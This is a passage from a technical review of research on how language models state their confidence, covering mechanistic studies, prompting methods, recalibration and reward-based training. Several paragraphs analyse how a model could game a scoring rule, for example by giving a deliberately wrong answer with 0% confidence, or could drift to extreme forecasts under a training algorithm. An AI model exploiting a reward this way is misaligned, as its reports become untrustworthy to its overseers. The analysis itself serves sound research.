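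Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked the same models for their confidence before and after answering. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, ECE was lower after answering (0.21, down from 0.29) and AUROC was higher (0.77, up from 0.61). Most other improvements were smaller, and on logic questions the confidence the two models gave before answering ranked answers better. The coding agents that estimated their chances of success before and after a task also showed no clear benefit from waiting. In the forecasting model covered by *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the forecast was largely settled before the reasoning began, which may be one reason why waiting does not always help.

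The order in which a model gives its confidence and its solution could thus reconcile the two findings, but nobody has tested this directly. An experiment could give the same models three prompts: one asking only for confidence, one asking for confidence and then a solution, and one asking for a solution and then confidence. It would compare ECE and AUROC across the prompts, along with the two directions at the moment the model writes its confidence. If the directions still oppose each other when confidence comes last, order does not explain the difference between the findings.

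### Ten components that raise stated confidence

Steering changes a whole layer's activations, so it does not show which parts of the model produce the high number. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for these parts in two post-trained models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with 3 billion parameters. They examined attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at each token.

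The model first answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second prompt with the right answer in its place. They measured the model's leaning toward high confidence just before it wrote the number:

confidence score = average logit of six high numbers − average logit of six low numbers

A logit is the raw value from which a model calculates a token's probability. Confidence numbers from 70 to 99 counted as high, and those from 0 to 30 as low. Zhao and colleagues used only the cases in which inserting the right answer sharply lowered this score, because in those cases the model was more confident in its wrong answer than in the right one.

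They estimated how much each connection between two components contributes to the confidence score by multiplying the change in its signal between the two prompts by the score's sensitivity to that signal. The 3,000 connections with the largest estimated contributions make up less than 0.6% of all connections, but on their own reproduced at least 70% of the difference between the two prompts. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the confidence score. They also added up the contributions by component and listed the top ten components for each model and question set. These lists overlapped heavily across question sets, and the components shown to have an effect of their own were mostly in the middle and later layers.

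The researchers intervened on these ten components in two ways while the model rated its confidence. In the first, they replaced each component's output with an average from the prompts with substituted answers. In the second, called steering, they subtracted part of the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. The table shows ECE on the full question sets, with the best steering strength for each. NQOpen, like PopQA, is a set of short factual questions.

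| Model and question set | Unchanged | Output replaced | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

Steering gave a similar result on Qwen2.5 7B, reducing ECE from 0.647 to 0.068 on PopQA. Changing only ten components can therefore remove much of the overconfidence in these models.

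A lower ECE does not show that the models became better at recognizing their mistakes. For Llama on PopQA, slightly stronger steering lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Average confidence moved closer to accuracy, but the individual reports probably distinguished right from wrong answers less well. A simple rescaling of the stated confidence, fitted to questions with known answers, gave a lower ECE than either intervention in all four cases the paper compares. Zhao and colleagues present their method as a way to find causes and do not claim that it calibrates better.

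In further substitutions with Qwen2.5 on PopQA, replacing the model's original answer with the right answer lowered the confidence score by 8.5 on average, compared with 7.7 for a plausible wrong answer and 8.7 for an unrelated phrase of similar length. The components thus raised confidence in whatever the model had originally answered, whether or not it was right. This resembles the own-answer bias, but here the substituted answers also appeared in the assistant's message, so the label alone cannot explain why confidence fell.

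*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) suggests why another small model, Qwen3-4B, so readily expresses high confidence. The researchers gave it logic scenarios in which a conclusion was either necessary or merely possible. Many of the model's internal features supported answers that expressed certainty, while only a few produced answers that expressed uncertainty. The model expressed certainty unless those few features overrode this default, and intervening on them reduced overconfident errors. The model was most overconfident when it was asked for a number.

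### Larger models and other tasks

Probes and steering require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can use them only on open models. The intervention results come mostly from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 27B is the main exception. Researchers do not know whether the same directions and components exist in the largest commercial models, although at least one of the behaviors, the own-answer bias, appears in GPT-5.2.

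Kale's probes extend part of the evidence to open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On factual, logical and mathematical questions, their AUROC was 0.05 to 0.15 higher than that of stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 30 models and ten tasks, and finds that stated and internal confidence agree only weakly on individual questions. They tend to agree more on easier tasks and in stronger pretrained models.

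Nearly all these experiments use questions with short answers that a program can check. The experiments on storage and on the ten components have not covered long answers or agents. A long answer has no single point at which the model finishes a claim and evaluates it, and an agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone asks how likely it is to succeed.

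## Correcting stated confidence without retraining

Most people who use a model cannot retrain it or change its activations, but they can reword the request, ask several times, or correct the reported number afterwards. Five prompting methods from 2025 and 2026 use these approaches. Two split the request into separate prompts, and the other three add a list of options, a record of past scores, or an instruction about how cautious to be. If complicated requests were the main cause of overconfidence, the first two methods should reduce it and the other three should make it worse.

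### Splitting the request

A model may state high confidence in several answers that cannot all be right. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use this inconsistency to correct the report. Their method, DiNCo, has four steps:

1. The model answers the question and produces several rival answers.
2. It rates its confidence in each answer in a separate prompt.
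3. A program divides the confidence in the original answer by the total for all the answers, unless the total is below 1.
4. The program averages the result with the agreement among sampled answers.

Writing f for the confidence in an answer, the third step is

normalized confidence = f(original) / max(1, f(original) + Σ wᵢ × f(rivalᵢ)).

A small language model sets the weights wᵢ. It gives a low weight to a rival answer that repeats another rival or does not contradict the original answer.

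In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked what a character in the film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case. It answered "A gun" with 100% confidence, but it also gave 100% to a bomb, 92% to a set of keys and 82% to a jar of spiders. The total was 5.91, so the normalized confidence was 1/5.91 = 17%. The reference answer is "A machine gun", so the method can also sharply lower confidence in an answer that is arguably right.

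The model has to rate each answer in a separate prompt. If it sees all the answers together, it can use simple arithmetic to make its ratings add up to 100%, which hides the inconsistency.

The next table gives results on SimpleQA's short factual questions. The text-only version of DiNCo uses stated percentages, while the full version uses P(True) and other token probabilities.

| | P(True) alone | Agreement among ten samples | DiNCo | DiNCo, text only |
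|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, ECE | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.089 | 0.161 |
| GPT-4.1, AUROC | 0.644 | 0.750 | 0.786 | 0.605 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ECE | 0.409 | 0.170 | 0.088 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AUROC | 0.617 | 0.748 | 0.762 | 0.697 |

The text-only version is well calibrated, but it ranks answers less well than agreement among samples does. A user who only wants to know which answers to check would do better to sample ten answers and count the matches.

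ECE was also lower in the text-only test when the task was split. GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.338 when it listed ten guesses with their probabilities in one reply, and 0.213 when it rated guesses from the same kind of list in separate prompts and a program normalized the ratings. Gemini's ECE fell from 0.535 to 0.208. AUROC fell slightly for GPT-4.1 and rose slightly for Gemini. Some of the improvement in ECE must come from the division used to normalize the ratings, which can only lower them.

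DiNCo also works on separate claims in a long answer. For biographies written by Qwen3-8B, it reduced ECE from 0.433 to 0.076. With five sampled answers and five rival answers per question, DiNCo takes 32% more computation than sampling ten answers. On trivia questions, even sampling 100 answers gave worse calibration than DiNCo.

Answer-Free Confidence Estimation separates the confidence report from the answer altogether. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, showed a model ten exam questions and asked how many it could answer correctly. A separate prompt asked for the answers, by letter only. For comparison, they also requested the ten answers and the estimate in a single prompt. The table gives average ECE over nine sets of physics, chemistry and biology questions, from high-school to expert level. (The averages come from the individual results,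 because the paper's own summary column appears to swap Claude and GPT-4o.)

| Model | One question, answer and confidence together | Ten questions, answers and estimate together | Ten questions, estimate in a separate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

The last two columns differ mainly in whether the answers and the estimate share a prompt, so they are good evidence that separating them reduces overconfidence. The effect was larger on 100 SimpleQA questions. When GPT-4o answered each question and rated its confidence in one prompt, it stated 87% confidence on average and got 31% right. With the separate estimate, it stated 25% and got 36% right.

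The method needs only two prompts for every ten questions, but it gives one number for all ten answers, so it cannot show which are wrong. It can also make models underconfident on easy questions. Llama's ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.171 on college biology, where it answers 90% of questions correctly.

### Adding to the request

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, added answer options to the SimpleQA questions. GPT-4o mini wrote three plausible wrong answers to each question, and the prompt listed these and the correct answer in random order.

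| Model | Accuracy, question alone | ECE, question alone | Accuracy, with options | ECE, with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 0.450 | 73.4% | 0.037 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% | 0.612 | 65.4% | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 0.750 | 47.4% | 0.320 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 0.810 | 44.0% | 0.361 |

Most of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, because the models' confidence hardly fell. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. By this calculation, adding the options lowers average confidence from about 80% to 77% for GPT-4o and from 86% to 80% for Llama 3 8B. The method shows how much the form of a question matters, but it cannot correct stated confidence in ordinary use because someone must already know the correct answer and put it in the prompt.

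REHEARSE adds feedback on the model's earlier confidence reports. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, first had each model play a 50-round game with multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a set that invites common misconceptions. In each round the model answered, stated a confidence c between 25% and 99%, and received a score:

score if right = 30 × log₂(4c)

score if wrong = 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3)

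Stating 90% confidence earns 55 points if the answer is right and loses 87 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is 70%, stating 90% earns 0.7 × 55 − 0.3 × 87 ≈ 12 points on average, while stating 70% earns about 19, so honest reporting earns the most points on average. The researchers placed a record of all 50 rounds, with a running verdict such as "OVERCONFIDENT", before every new question and told the model to think step by step.

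The next table shows the two additions separately. The figures are averages for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-20B and o3-mini on exam questions, trivia and school mathematics.

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Game record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| "Think step by step" | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

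Step-by-step reasoning accounts for most of the gain, largely because it improves the answers. On school mathematics, Llama's accuracy rose from 13% to 82% when the researchers used both additions. The game record has a smaller effect. Adding it to step-by-step reasoning lowered ECE from 0.166 to 0.130 with almost no change in accuracy, so better answers cannot explain the drop. The game record did not improve the ranking of answers.

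The scoring formula itself may matter little. Fang and colleagues also tried a rule that adds c − 0.25 for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. Under this rule, a model with more than a 50% chance of being right scores highest by stating the maximum confidence, so the rule does not reward honesty, although they describe it as doing so. Yet the two rules' average ECEs differed by only 0.011. The models were probably responding to a record of their mistakes rather than calculating which confidence would score best.

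The game takes 50 extra calls, and its record makes every later prompt longer. It also needs 50 questions with known answers, although they do not have to resemble the ones the model will face later.

SteerConf asks the same question five times, with instructions ranging from "very cautious" to "very confident". The very cautious prompt tells the model to give most of its answers low confidence. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, combine the five replies as follows:

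confidence = μ × (share of replies with the most common answer) × 1/(1 + σ/μ)

Here μ is the average of the five stated confidences and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the reports are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, and four of the five answers agree. Then μ is 0.80 and σ is 0.14, and the result is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 54%. The result cannot exceed the average report, so the formula suits overconfident models but can worsen the calibration of others. When Llama 3 70B answered business ethics questions without step-by-step reasoning, the formula raised its ECE from 0.150 to 0.265.

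With step-by-step reasoning, SteerConf reduced GPT-4's average ECE over seven question sets from 0.107 to 0.072 and raised its average AUROC from 0.655 to 0.811. Some of the improvement comes from asking five times. On five of the sets, GPT-3.5's AUROC was 0.564 with one reply, 0.730 with five replies to the same prompt and 0.754 with SteerConf. For Llama 3 the figures were 0.565, 0.652 and 0.745, so varying the wording helped it more than it helped GPT-3.5. Every question takes five calls, and the GPT-4 experiments cost about $1,500.

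Adding one instruction to the prompt can make a model's stated confidence more informative. On counting problems, GPT-3.5 stated 100% confidence in answers that were right half the time. When the prompt told it to be very cautious, answers it stated with 100% confidence were right about 90% of the time, and those it stated with 10% confidence were right about 10% of the time.

### Is complexity the problem?

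The table compares one result for each method. The models and questions differ, so it cannot show which method is best.

| Method | Change to the request | Calls | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiNCo | Splits it | About 10 per question | 0.547 → 0.089 | 0.644 → 0.786 |
| Answer-free estimation | Splits it | 2 per ten questions | 0.232 → 0.132 | None for single answers |
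| Answer options | Adds options | 1 per question | 0.450 → 0.037 | Not reported |
| REHEARSE | Adds a record and reasoning | 50 once, then 1 per question | 0.311 → 0.130 | 0.641 → 0.677 |
| SteerConf | Adds an instruction and repeats | 5 per question | 0.107 → 0.072 | 0.655 → 0.811 |

Both kinds of method reduce ECE, so the number of instructions cannot be the main cause of overconfidence. What an added instruction leads the model to do seems to matter more. "Think step by step" lengthens the request, but it lets the model work out the answer and find reasons for doubt.

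A longer game can still make calibration somewhat worse. When Fang and colleagues extended the game from 50 to 100 rounds, Llama's ECE on hard exam questions rose from 0.329 to 0.382. On school mathematics, its ECE was 0.077 with ten rounds and 0.106 with 50.

The success of splitting is also weaker evidence than it seems that complex requests cause poor confidence reports. In answer-free estimation, the model gives its estimate without seeing an answer of its own. This reduces the own-answer bias, as does presenting the answer as the user's, and reducing that bias may matter more than shortening the request. A fair test of complexity would keep the answer visible and vary only the number of other requirements.

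This evidence doesn't show whether asking for the answer and the confidence in separate messages prevents missing answers or missing confidence numbers. Getting the answer first protects it from a badly worded confidence request, but Mistral 7B often gave no readable number even when asked for it separately.

### Recalibration on labeled answers

A developer can also leave the prompt alone and correct the numbers afterwards. This requires a set of labeled answers, meaning answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Suppose a model has answered 200 such questions:

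| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 80% | 60 | 33 | 55% |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% |

From then on, a program replaces every report of 95% with 70%, every 80% with 55% and every 60% with 50%. On these 200 answers, ECE falls from 0.22 to zero and the Brier score from 0.281 to 0.229. ECE on new questions of the same kind will be small but not zero, because the rates measured on 200 answers are only estimates.

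A lookup table like this needs enough answers at every level. Platt scaling instead fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

corrected = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b))

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, merging neighboring confidence levels when the higher one has lower observed accuracy. Temperature scaling is simpler. It divides ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the stated confidence, by one fitted positive number, so it cannot move a report from above 50% to below it.

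*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested these corrections on eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 200 labeled questions per task. Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of its science questions right and had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

Recalibration usually works well on stated confidence, though not always. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Platt scaling reduced Llama 3.2 3B's ECE on the obscure facts of PopQA from 0.568 to 0.008. On MMLU, where ECE started at 0.176, Platt scaling reduced it to 0.026, but a method that works like the lookup table raised it to 0.232. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares confidence with a model's success rate over repeated attempts, also found large improvements from isotonic regression,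 though in a few cases ECE was already below 0.02 and the correction made it slightly worse.

### When nearly all the reports are the same

In the table of 200 answers, the correction leaves AUROC at 0.60. It lowers the stated confidence from 95% to 70% for 30 wrong answers and 70 right ones alike, so the new number doesn't distinguish between them. If a saturated model marks all 200 answers 95%, the correction changes every report to 61.5%, the model's overall accuracy, and AUROC stays at 0.5.

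Shen proves that if a correction g always turns a higher reported confidence into a higher corrected value, any set of answers selected by a threshold on the corrected values could also be selected by a threshold on the original reports. Accepting answers with a corrected confidence of at least t is the same as accepting those whose original report was at least g⁻¹(t), the report that g turns into t. A lookup table can reverse the order of two confidence levels if the lower one proves more accurate, but it cannot separate answers with the same report. Isotonic regression can even lose information. In Shen's tests, it merged an average of 20 confidence levels into five.

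Gemma 3 12B, for example, got 89.2% of the science questions right and had an ECE of 0.051 after Platt scaling, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence was almost useless for finding errors. Shen also looked for confidence thresholds that would, with 95% certainty, keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 20%. Only 3 of the 22 model-task combinations had one. None had a threshold for a 10% limit, partly because 200 labeled answers are too few to guarantee such a low rate.

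A developer with a few hundred labeled answers can correct the general level of confidence with little computation, so a prompting method that needs five or ten calls per question is worth using mainly if it raises AUROC. DiNCo with token probabilities and SteerConf raised AUROC in most tests.

### New kinds of question

A correction also works only if a given stated confidence corresponds to the same accuracy on new questions as on the questions used to make the correction. If answers marked 95% are right 70% of the time on trivia but 30% of the time on medical questions, a table made from trivia will still turn 95% into 70% on the medical questions.

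Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested this directly, using token probabilities rather than stated confidence. They fitted a correction on one set of mathematics problems and applied it unchanged to another. GSMHard is a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Negative values in the table mean that ECE improved:

| Model | Fitted on | Applied to | Change in ECE, isotonic | Change in ECE, temperature scaling |
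|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSMHard | GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | GSMHard | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSMHard | GSM8K | +0.242 | −0.011 |

Llama got 82% of the GSM8K problems right but only 35% of the GSMHard problems, so a correction learned on GSMHard lowers its confidence far too much on GSM8K. A correction learned on GSM8K still helps on GSMHard, because a small reduction is better than none. Moving a correction between models can be worse. With isotonic regression, the correction fitted to Qwen on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same problems by 0.458.

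Shen found a similar problem with stated confidence. With thresholds that kept errors within 20% on science questions, all five models tested exceeded that limit on TruthfulQA, by 1.3 to 30.6 points. Llama 3.1 8B answered 96% of the questions and got almost half of those wrong. Moon's conversion of P(True), fitted on well-known trivia, had also failed on more obscure facts.

The remedy is to label some answers of the new kind. Ma and colleagues found that 50 examples helped considerably, and that harder sets needed fewer because a small sample was more likely to include confident mistakes. In *Pinocchio* (2026), a separately trained program estimates a model's confidence. On subjects left out of its training, about 100 labeled answers reduced its ECE from 0.271 to 0.050 but did not restore the AUROC it had lost.

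## Training models to report confidence

Recalibration cannot distinguish between answers with the same stated confidence, but training might teach a model to state different levels of confidence for them. Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stated confidence does not affect this reward, so the reward does not discourage a model from always stating 100%, and preference training can encourage this. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore score the stated confidence as well as the answer.

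### A reward for both the answer and the report

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It subtracts the Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = y − (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

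p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = p² − (p − c)².

The last term is zero when c = p, so an honest report gets the highest average reward, p². Since p² rises with p, the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 when the model reports 70% and 0.40 when it reports 100%. An answer with a 40% chance gets an average of only 0.16, even with an honest report.

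If the Brier penalty were the whole reward, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR, doing this earns 0, which is less than an honest report earns on average for any answer that might be right. A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest reports, but it has no upper limit and can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. For example, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported honestly, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

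Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence. The researchers then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets, including trivia, science and mathematics:

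| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness, plus a second model that judges the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training for correctness only, the model's ECE equals its share of wrong answers and its AUROC is 0.50, the same scores as a model that always stated 100% confidence. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, its ECE of 0.21 is much better than 0.46 but still large. Damani and colleagues also note that the model may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

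The results of training on mathematics were less clear. RLCR reduced ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10, but the second model did equally well and had a higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. Starting with 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

The RLCR reward improved calibration more than the instruction to analyze uncertainty did. Adding that instruction for the model trained only for correctness reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when instructed to skip the analysis, which made its replies less than half as long. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

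### Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1

A reward that favors honesty can still produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 Polymarket questions and related news headlines. The reward was the Brier penalty with a minus sign. One version used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several replies to each question and compares them:

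advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. A model trained this way without further safeguards put 39.3% of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. In one reply, its reasoning described the chance as "almost zero", but its forecast was 0.000.

Turtel and colleagues blame the division by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and half of the sampled forecasts are 90% and half are 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.01. If it does not, the 90% forecast scores better by 0.19. The 90% forecast therefore scores better on average, by 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences equally large, so training pushes the model toward 100% nine times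 out of ten.

Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were in the two extreme groups, but some replies mixed Chinese and English or contained gibberish. The researchers then added penalties for such text and trained on 100,000 more questions. This made gibberish less common, and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme. Extreme forecasts can be justified because some events are nearly certain, so ECE is a better test. The version without the division, trained on the larger set, had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.089 before training and 0.093 for OpenAI's o1. Market prices were still better, with an ECE of 0.043 and a Brier score of 0.151, compared with a Brier score of 0.192 for the model.

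The reward also discouraged missing reports by giving any reply without a readable probability the maximum penalty of 1, as if the model had been certain and wrong.

### How habitual numbers limit learning

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence numbers that a model writes. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) define the confidence prior as the distribution of these numbers before such training. They sampled answers to mathematics problems from three models, including Qwen3-8B. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers, and they gave high numbers even to most wrong answers.

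Suppose a model writes a particular number with probability π. Training changes that number's logit in proportion to

π × (average reward for that number − average reward over all numbers).

If π is tiny, the change is tiny too, however good the number is. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 95% with probability 0.98 and 30% with probability 0.02. Writing 30% earns 0.42 more on average than writing 95%, and 0.41 more than the overall average, but the change is only 0.02 × 0.41 = 0.008. If the model wrote each number half the time, writing 30% would earn 0.21 more than the overall average, and the change would be 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105, about 13 times as large.

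When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model still used only a few confidence values for each question. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics sets than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt receives a target confidence:

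target = ½ × (share of the 50 attempts that are right) + ½ × (1 if this attempt is right, 0 if it is wrong)

If 30 of the 50 attempts are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The average target is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, the same as the model's success rate. Because the model solves many questions either every time or never, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore choose equal numbers of examples for every target value. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the right ones, so it isn't trained to produce wrong solutions.

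The next table gives averages for eight mathematics sets and eight sets on other subjects. All the training used mathematics problems.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
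| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

RLCR alone raised AUROC on the mathematics sets from 0.719 to 0.824, so the habitual numbers seem to slow learning rather than prevent it. CalibSFT alone worsened the ranking of answers on other subjects, but the reinforcement learning that followed more than made up for the loss. Wang and colleagues found that the extra stage improved average ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

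The stage also helped with every form of report tested. After both kinds of training, AUROC on mathematics was 0.863 with percentages and 0.796 with the words "low", "medium" and "high", so the trained model used the finer scale well. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) instead replaces the written number with a value read from the model, which training can adjust directly.

### ConfTuner and CogAlign

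Supervised training can also take every possible number into account at once. In the method of Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, the model answers a question, and a program reads the probability πᵢ that it would write each whole number i from 0 to 100 as its confidence. Training then minimizes

loss = Σ πᵢ × (y − i/100)².

This is the average Brier penalty over all the numbers the model might have written. On average it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. The method requires only knowing whether each answer is right, so nobody has to choose a target confidence. The probabilities of rarely written numbers still change slowly, because the derivative of this loss also contains the factor π, but learning no longer depends on whether the model happens to write those numbers.

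ConfTuner needed only 2,000 HotpotQA questions and four minutes of training on four graphics processors. Over five question sets, average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral 8B and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5 7B. AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.62 before training and from 0.67 to 0.69 after. Qwen2.5's ECE improved least and was still 0.42 on HotpotQA, the set it had trained on.

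Although the training used only percentages, it also improved the ranking of answers when the prompt asked for "high", "medium" or "low". The trained Llama model could also rate GPT-4o's answers, and its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own reports. A developer could therefore use a small trained model to check a commercial model that outsiders cannot retrain.

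CogAlign uses reinforcement learning to bring stated confidence close to a target that the researchers calculate beforehand. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, sample ten answers to each question. If none is right, the target is

0.25 × (1 − share of "I don't know" replies) × (1 − spread of the wrong answers).

The spread is 0 if all the wrong answers agree and 1 if all ten differ. Ten identical wrong answers therefore get a target of 25%, and ten different ones get 0%. The researchers want the report to reflect what the model believes, and they treat a repeated error as a firmly held false belief. But a user who wants to know whether the answer is true needs a report of 0% in both cases.

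Even so, this target worked better in their tests than the plain share of right answers. On the two kinds of question used in training, Llama 3 8B's ECE fell from 0.265 to 0.075 with this target and to 0.102 with the plain share. AUROC rose from 0.594 to 0.642 and 0.614, respectively.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

A model can learn to give better confidence reports without learning to recognize its errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They defined accuracy as the probability the model gives to the right option. They also measured consistency, which depends only on how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

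consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it gives every option the same probability.

Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics outside the training set. Part of this improvement may come from a change in how confidence was reported, because after training the researchers read the predictions with a linear probe instead of asking for a number in words.

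The models' predictions followed accuracy more closely on questions similar to the training data, and consistency more closely on less familiar questions. Yax and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on some types of arithmetic and tested it on a closely related type. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In a separate test, they trained it on some medical topics and tested it on others, which differed more from each other than the arithmetic types did, and the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency on questions about science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the predictions moved closer to consistency as the questions became less similar to the training data.

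Consistency cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model gives 97% of its probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, but its consistency is 0.88 either way, so a report based on consistency will be just as high when the favored option is wrong. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, even on the many questions where it almost always chose a wrong option.

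Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns which kinds of question it gets wrong when they are similar to its training data, much as an outside observer could. On unfamiliar questions, they suggest, it can rely only on how consistent its own answers are. This may also be why models trained with RLCR are less well calibrated on new kinds of question. But the ten models Yax and colleagues tested were small and answered without reasoning, so the finding may not apply to reasoning models.

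### A training set with hardly any low confidence

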